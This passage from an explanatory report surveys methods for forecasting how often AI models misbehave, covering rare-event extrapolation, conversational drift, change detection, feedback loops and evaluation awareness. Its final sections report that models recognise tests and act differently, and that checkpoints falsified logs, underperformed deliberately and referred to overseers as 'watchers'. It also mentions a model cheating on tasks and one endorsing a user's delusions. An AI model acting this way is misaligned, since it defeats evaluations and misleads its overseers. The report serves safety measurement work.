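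Replayed conversations look much less like tests than most tests do. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two related measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Replays therefore reduce the problem of models behaving better when they notice a test, which Kaplan could not rule out for written questions.

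Outside researchers can use the same method with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often.

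A rate can also change while a version stays in use. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. Changes to the system prompt caused some of this variation. A forecast for "GPT-5.4" therefore needs to include the weeks it covers, and recent conversations are probably a better basis than older ones.

### From a small test to millions of queries

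Replaying a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million, but a popular service may produce that failure every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from a much smaller test, assuming that later queries differ from the test queries only in number.

One forecasting method uses the fact that a query can be risky even if the model answered it safely when tested. A query's elicitation probability $p$ is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. It might be one in a million for most queries and one in a hundred for a few. Those few account for much of the risk, so the method predicts the highest $p$ among $n$ queries.

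Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern. Convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls along a straight line. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

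The slope $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a $p$ above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above one in 10,000. The quantity $-\ln p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the formula makes it fall by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

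| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ for the riskiest query | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

Only the first two columns come from the test. If the second value were 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a million queries would be 1.2% instead of 6.5%. Fitting ten scores is a little safer than fitting two, but the forecast still depends heavily on a few queries.

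Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The method used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority must have been wrong by very large factors. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time with the new method, compared with 72% with the bell curve.

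The method did better at predicting the share of queries whose $p$ exceeds a threshold such as 50%. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, even though each test contained too few such queries to measure the share directly. The bell curve was off by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude.

Many small risks can also add up. The chance that at least one of $n$ answers shows the behaviour is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

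If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behaviour, the chance that at least one of them produces it is 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a program can read directly from the model. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained the keyword. In three quarters of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest $p$ would exceed 50%.

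The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means covering a million times as many. Because the line uses the logarithm of the number of queries, this extends it only about twice as far as a thousandfold increase does. But Jones and colleagues did not check whether the line stays straight that far, because generating so many queries would have cost too much. Attackers may also change their requests once they learn what works, which breaks the assumption that later queries resemble the test. A developer could reduce that problem by repeating the estimate on recent queries during use.

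### Long conversations

An early lapse in a conversation can make later ones more likely, producing runaway drift, as in GPT-2's repetition loops. Behaviour may also move away from its starting point and then level off.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift usually settles. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user increasingly asked for a chattier style. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn $t$, the researchers measured the KL divergence $D_t$ between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reference. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

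$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The level at which the average change is zero is $D^* = -a/b$. For the rewriting task, the results included:

| Model | Reminders of the rules | $b$ | Estimated level $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
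| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls the model back, but pure noise around a constant average would give a slope $b$ of −1. The equation is the AR(1) model in another form, where $1+b$ is the share of a deviation that remains at the next turn. When $b$ is −1, none remains, and each reading is independent of the last. A slope of −2.44 implies that deviations change sign and grow by 44% each turn instead of shrinking. The slopes are also very uncertain, because eight turns provide only seven changes.

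The simpler observation that divergence did not keep growing within these short conversations is more convincing. If successive readings are nearly independent, the average so far should forecast the next reading better than the latest reading alone.

In the customer experiment, reminders of the goal reduced the average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised a judge's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the larger Llama's estimated level rose slightly with reminders. Divergence from GPT-4.1 is an indirect measure of behaviour, since a model can differ from GPT-4.1 in wording while following every rule.

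The subject of a conversation can matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant manner from the characters it can play, such as a poet or a ghost. Another AI played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models, with 100 conversations per model on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

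The latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in a model's position along this axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous turn. This suggests the position depends mostly on what the user has just said. In one conversation, a model playing a dealer in inside information returned to its usual manner after several practical questions, and then refused the next harmful request half the time.

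The models drifted in emotional conversations because the users' messages became more personal. A user's next message depends partly on the model's last reply, so the user and the model can push each other further, as in a conversation where a model increasingly endorsed a user's delusions about AI consciousness. A forecast for turn 15 therefore depends on what the user will say by then. Past conversations of the same kind are probably a better guide than a trend line drawn through the first few turns.

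A model's position on the axis only roughly predicts how often it will give harmful answers. *The Assistant Axis* found a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position in one turn and its rate of harmful answers in the next. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the usual manner, but the one playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

A forecaster can predict behaviour that happens once, such as abandoning a correct answer, from the chance of it happening at each turn. Suppose a model gives way to 20% of objections on half of the questions and to 2% on the other half, and it has kept a correct answer through two objections. The average rate of 11% suggests a 39% chance that it will keep the answer through eight more. But an answer that has survived two objections is more likely to belong to the 2% half, which raises the chance to 58%. A forecaster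 who ignored the differences between questions would overestimate drift.

### Memory and learning during use

A memory feature changes behaviour by adding stored notes to the input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes this from continual learning, in which use of the system changes the weights. The operator can delete a stored note that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

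There is little direct evidence on how memory changes behaviour rates over months, but the replay method could be used to estimate its effect. A developer could send the same messages to the same model with an empty memory, a month of notes and three months of notes. If the flattery rates were 5%, 7% and 8%, the differences would estimate the effect of memory. The overall rate would also depend on the share of replies that went to users with each amount of notes. If 50% of replies went to users with no notes, 30% to those with a month's and 20% to those with three months', the forecast would be 6.2%. When the feature is new, nobody has three months of notes yet, so the developer would have to build them from older conversations.

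The effects of continual learning are harder to forecast because the model's weights keep changing after the developer tests them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns that giving way usually satisfies people, it may gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. According to the Initiative, continual learning at scale has not yet reached frontier models.

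The article proposes limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, with a new evaluation when it passes them. A forecast can estimate how long the old evaluation will remain valid. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests, the limit is 90%, and the log-odds of refusal fall by 0.02 per day. The system will reach the limit after

$$\frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)-\ln(0.90/0.10)}{0.02} \approx 37 \text{ days}.$$

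If the rate of decline could be from 0.01 to 0.03 per day, the forecast range is 25 to 75 days, and a cautious operator would test again before day 25. But a system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests, so frequent testing may improve its behaviour only on those tests.

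## Forecasting when the conditions of change do not stay fixed

Every forecasting method relies on something staying the same. A curve law assumes that the data will not change, a replay assumes that future conversations will resemble the replayed ones, and a trend line assumes that whatever moved the rate last month will keep moving it. When such an assumption fails, the process is nonstationary, and the right response depends on what has changed.

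### Four kinds of change

- The inputs shift. The weights stay fixed but users bring different material, like the patents for new inventions in Thomas and colleagues' tests.
- The training recipe changes. For example, a developer adds new coding problems halfway through a reinforcement-learning run.
- The measuring instrument changes. A developer replaces the grader, or the model starts to recognise the test as a test.
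- The forecast or the model alters the outcome. A forecast of rising cheating leads the developer to close a loophole, so cheating falls, or a model's own answers become its next training data.

A shift in inputs is the easiest change to correct for. Suppose a model flatters users in 4% of replies about code and 12% of replies about personal problems. If personal problems grow from a quarter of messages to half, the forecaster can calculate that the overall rate will rise from 6% to 8% without fitting a trend line. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes earlier work that reweights past data in a similar way. Reweighting requires the behaviour on each kind of input to stay the same, and the forecaster has to know the new mixture or estimate it very accurately.

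Reweighting doesn't help with a new recipe, because no past reading shows that recipe's effect. Even SimHack's forecasts for new recipes relied on familiar problems. When the grader changes, the developer can have the old and new graders label the same stored replies. If the old grader flags 5% and the new one flags 7%, two percentage points of any later rise come from the change of grader.

Keeping the old weights also helps to separate the causes of a change in score. If they now score differently on the old questions by more than sampling noise, the grader, the server or a setting has changed.

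### How much history to use

When forecasters don't know what has changed, they often discard old readings and average the recent ones. Suppose the true rate rises by $d$ points per reading and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of $s$. The mean of the last $w$ readings describes the middle of the window, which is $(w+1)/2$ readings before the one to be predicted. Its expected squared error, as a forecast of the next true rate, is

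$$\frac{d^2(w+1)^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{w}.$$

The first term is the error from lagging behind the drift, and the second is the remaining noise. With $d = 0.5$ and $s = 2$:

| Readings in the window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from lag | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 7.56 |
| Error from noise | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Total | 4.25 | 2.56 | 2.33 | 3.05 | 7.96 |

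The best window here is three readings. If the drift were a tenth as fast, the best window would be about 14. A forecaster rarely knows $d$ in advance, so they have to choose the window by testing several lengths on past data, which works only if the drift continues at a similar speed.

If the drift is steady, a straight line forecasts better than a mean. A line fitted to the last ten readings and extended by one step has an expected squared error of 1.87, compared with 2.33 for the best mean. But the line uses more past readings, so it depends more on the drift continuing. If the rise stopped five readings ago, the line's error grows to 2.31, while the error of the three-reading mean falls to 1.33.

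Sudden jumps cause larger errors when the averaging window is long. After a 6-point upward jump, a ten-reading mean is on average 5.4 points too low after one new reading and 3 points too low after five. The forecaster should drop all readings from before the jump, but must first detect it.

### Change-point detection

A change point is a moment when the statistical behaviour of a series changes abruptly. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives false-alarm rate and detection delay as the two standard measures of a detector. Reducing one usually increases the other.

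Suppose readings vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the true rate then jumps to 6%. A rule that flags any reading above 8% gives a false alarm about once in 740 readings, but takes 44 readings on average to detect the jump. Lowering the threshold to 7% cuts the delay to about 6 readings, but raises the false alarm rate to one in 44.

Combining several readings makes a better detector. A method E. S. Page proposed in 1954 keeps a running total of how far each reading is above or below 5.5%, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an alarm set at 5 percentage points, it detects the same jump after about 10 readings and gives a false alarm roughly once in 900 readings. An hourly test would produce 10 readings in about ten hours, but a training run may have only ten checkpoints in total.

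Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid a yes-or-no alarm. Their method computes a probability for every possible time since the last change. With each new reading, that time either grows by one or returns to zero, and the method gives more weight to the possibilities that predicted the reading well. *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) shows how to forecast from the result:

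$$P(y_{t+1}\mid y_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(y_{t+1}\mid r,\ \text{last } r \text{ readings})\;P(r\mid y_{1:t}).$$

Here $r$ is the number of readings since the last change. If there is a 70% chance that the rate changed three readings ago and has averaged 9% since, and a 30% chance that it has not changed and averages 6%, the forecast is 8.1%. The formula averages over all the possible windows, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

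This form of the method assumes that readings between changes vary around a constant level, and that the level before a change gives no information about the level after it. Slow drift breaks the first assumption. Detection is also still delayed, because a single unusual reading could be an outlier or the start of a change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes the use of change detection on commercial AI services. For more than four months, the researchers made hourly checks of 189 endpoints (addresses through which programs reach a model) from 10 providers. Each check asked for one token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the candidate tokens. The researchers reported a change only if their test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, even for models with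 public weights.

In tests on models that the researchers had altered, the method separated changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.915, at a cost of $0.14 a year. A method based on a standard knowledge test scored 0.878 and cost $332. The confidence intervals overlap, so the first method's main advantage is its price. On the real services, nobody could check most of the alarms against a record of what the provider had done.

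A change in one token's probabilities also doesn't show whether behaviour got better or worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes of such a change, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). So an alarm is most useful for deciding when to run a larger behavioural test. In a case Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Hourly checks could have helped to date that change.

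### Ranges that widen after misses

Another response to unknown changes is to keep the forecasting method and adjust its stated uncertainty. Conformal inference builds a range from the forecaster's own past errors. With nine past errors, the range extends from the forecast by the size of the largest error in both directions. If all ten errors, including the next one, are equally likely to occur in any order, the next one has a one in ten chance of being the largest. The range then has a 90% chance of containing the true value, however poor the forecasting method is.

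Drift breaks this argument because recent errors tend to be larger than old ones. Gibbs and Candès therefore let the method respond to its misses. Let $\alpha$ be the target share of misses, $\alpha_t$ the working error level at time $t$, and $k$ a step size. After each outcome,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + k\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The next range is wide enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of past errors.

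With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, a miss moves the working level from 0.10 to $0.10 + 0.05 \times (0.10 - 1) = 0.055$. With 20 past errors, the range then extends by the 19th smallest error instead of the 18th. Each success raises the level by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. Three misses in a row bring the level to −0.035, and the next seven ranges cover every possible value, which makes them useless for planning.

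Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target over time, with no assumption about the data. After $T$ forecasts, it differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+k}{T\,k}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.10$ and a step size of 0.05, the share of forecasts that miss can differ from the 10% target by at most $19/T$ after $T$ forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts, between 8.1 and 11.9% will have missed. After 20, the limit is 95 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound is therefore much more useful for an hourly monitor than for a single training run. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, which gives steadier ranges but requires nearly ten times as many forecasts for the same bound.

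The bound doesn't guarantee coverage at the moment of a break. The method widens its range only after a miss, so the first reading after a break may fall far outside the range. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the bound a weaker guarantee than the one ordinary conformal inference gives, because it applies only on average over the stream of data. A rule that covered every possible value nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time could satisfy it, even though its forecasts would be worthless.

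Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of stock prices, refitting their forecasting model each day to the latest 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four where ordinary conformal ranges had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% coverage on all 12. But they measured coverage over 500 days at a time, so ten misses in a row would lower the figure by only about 2 points, even if those were the days that mattered to an AI developer.

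### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also be wrong because people acted on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank expects an applicant to default on a loan and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A higher forecast of bad behaviour in an AI system often leads to less of it, because the developer acts on the forecast. Suppose a model would cheat on 12% of tasks if its developer did nothing, and for each percentage point of cheating forecast, the developer filters enough data to lower the rate by half a point. The developer forecasts 12% for the next version, filters heavily, and gets 6%. It then forecasts 6%, filters less, and gets 9%. If it keeps using the latest result as its next forecast, the following rates are 7.5% and 8.25%, and the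 rate eventually settles at 8%, where the forecast and the outcome agree. If the filtering removed a full point for each point forecast, the rate would alternate between 0% and 12% forever.

Perdomo and colleagues call the point of agreement performatively stable. A model with parameters $\theta$ leads to a distribution of outcomes $D(\theta)$, and a stable model is the best fit to the outcomes it causes:

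$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on an outcome $z$. They prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the outcomes can move when the parameters change by one unit. If the loss curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere and its slope changes no faster than $\beta$, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so this factor is at most $\varepsilon$, which is why the cheating rate settles when the sensitivity is 0.5 but not when it is 1.

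A stable forecast doesn't always have the lowest average error. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ when the forecast is $0.5 + \theta$. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though heads comes up only 77% of the time, because the forecast makes the coin more predictable. Rewarding forecasters for low error can therefore reward them for influencing events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so an accurate record doesn't prove that a forecast was harmless.

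The convergence proof also assumes that the same model always produces the same outcomes, no matter when the developer releases it. This would be false if users learned from earlier versions. Later work has relaxed other conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a form of stability without the limit on sensitivity. In this form, a random choice among all the models released so far is stable, even if no single model is. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the developer may have to release a great many models to get there.

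A developer can avoid some of the confusion by making a separate forecast for each option, for instance how often the model will cheat with no filtering, light filtering and heavy filtering. Acting on the forecast then doesn't make it wrong. However, the forecasts for the rejected options stay untested unless the developer also trains a model without the intervention.

### Models trained on their own output

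Models can also change the data used to train later models, because developers collect training text from the web, where text from today's models appears. This can lead to a loss of quality and variety, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named model collapse.

The simplest case is a Gaussian (bell curve) that someone repeatedly refits to its own samples:

1. Draw 100 numbers from the current curve.
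2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Use these as the next curve, and repeat.

If the variance is estimated as the average squared distance from the sample mean, it shrinks by 1% per round on average, because the sample points lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean. After 100 rounds, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original variance remains on average.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analyse a version that removes this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The variance of every sequence still shrinks towards zero, but the average variance stays constant because a few sequences have a very large variance. After 100 rounds, the median sequence has about 36% of its original variance, and the middle 95% of sequences range from about 2% to 600%. The state after 100 rounds is therefore hard to forecast, even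 though eventual collapse is certain. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) accordingly treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters.

Suresh and colleagues show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. For a model that only learns how often each word occurs, they show that the chance it still produces a word after $k$ rounds is at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$, where $\lambda$ is the number of times the word appeared in the original data. After 100 rounds, a word that appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, but the lower bound for a word that appeared 10 times is only about 10%. Rare material disappears first, and a test of average quality may not show the loss.

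These examples discard the real data after the first round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares this with keeping all the data, real and synthetic, and adding to it in each round. In linear regression, the test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace old, but stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models. The limit comes from the shrinking share of each new batch. By round $k$ a batch is only $1/k$ of the data, and its noise adds $1/k^2$ to the squared error, so the total can't exceed

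$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first model. With replacement, it would be 100 times as large after 100 rounds. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple language model, which avoids total collapse if each round includes enough real data.

A bounded loss may still be serious. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That result limits how much a model can improve, so it is compatible with a bound on how much worse the model can get. None of this work forecasts how often a model will show a particular behaviour. Developers also select synthetic text instead of sampling it at random, so a habit that the selection favours could spread instead of fading.

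### When a model recognises the test

A test measures a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model treats the test like ordinary use. If evaluation awareness, the tendency to recognise tests, grows during training, the test measures something different even though the questions and the grader stay the same.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect it is being tested and on 2% when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests at the start of training and 20.6% at the end, the measured rate falls from 9.8% to 8.4%. The model still cheats just as often when it doesn't suspect a test, but a forecaster who extends this trend would predict further improvement.

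The two recognition rates in this example were measured by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and reported in September 2025. During part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that the share stayed at zero on tests of ability, and that newer training runs have shown similar increases in reasoning about grading and oversight. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test such remarks became more common while the reasoning hardly changed in length.

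The effect on behaviour was less regular than in the worked example. In several tests, harmful actions stayed frequent or increased as the model wrote more about being graded. Nor did the trend continue in one direction after this stage. The table compares a late checkpoint of the same run with the released model:

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
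| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether, on the first test, the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. They also found that the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever was checking it. A detector built on a fixed list of words would have missed part of the rise.

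Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured awareness at four stages of Olmo 3's training. They sampled 3,000 responses per stage to questions from an honesty test, and a judge looked for signs that the model thought it was being tested:

| Share of responses with any sign | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
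| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from signs that the judge rated weak or ambiguous. In the larger model, clear signs fell from 0.53% of responses to 0.13%. The increase therefore depends heavily on the judge's threshold for counting something as a sign.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness in the activations of six open models. At the best layer of each model, a simple measure separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. But across individual questions, the correlation between this internal measure and what the models wrote was never stronger than 0.19, so a forecaster can't substitute one for the other.

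Reports on commercial models show the same difficulty. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes less spoken awareness of being tested than in Opus 4.5, but warns that the newer model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The drop could therefore mean that the model is less aware of tests or that it mentions them less often. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, spoken awareness then rose by about 30%, mostly because the model refused more often and phrased its refusals differently. Internal measurements suggested that it privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

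Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "concerning hints" that the model was aware of being evaluated and reasoned about grading, but only modest effects on its behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, again with modest effects.

Recalibrating for a change in test awareness is harder than recalibrating for a new grader, because a developer can run two graders on the same replies but can't make a new model respond as if it had the old one's awareness of tests. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, reduces the problem. Researchers can also suppress the internal signs of awareness and measure how much behaviour changes, but the intervention may have other effects. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong interventions on the activations made one model return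 empty answers.
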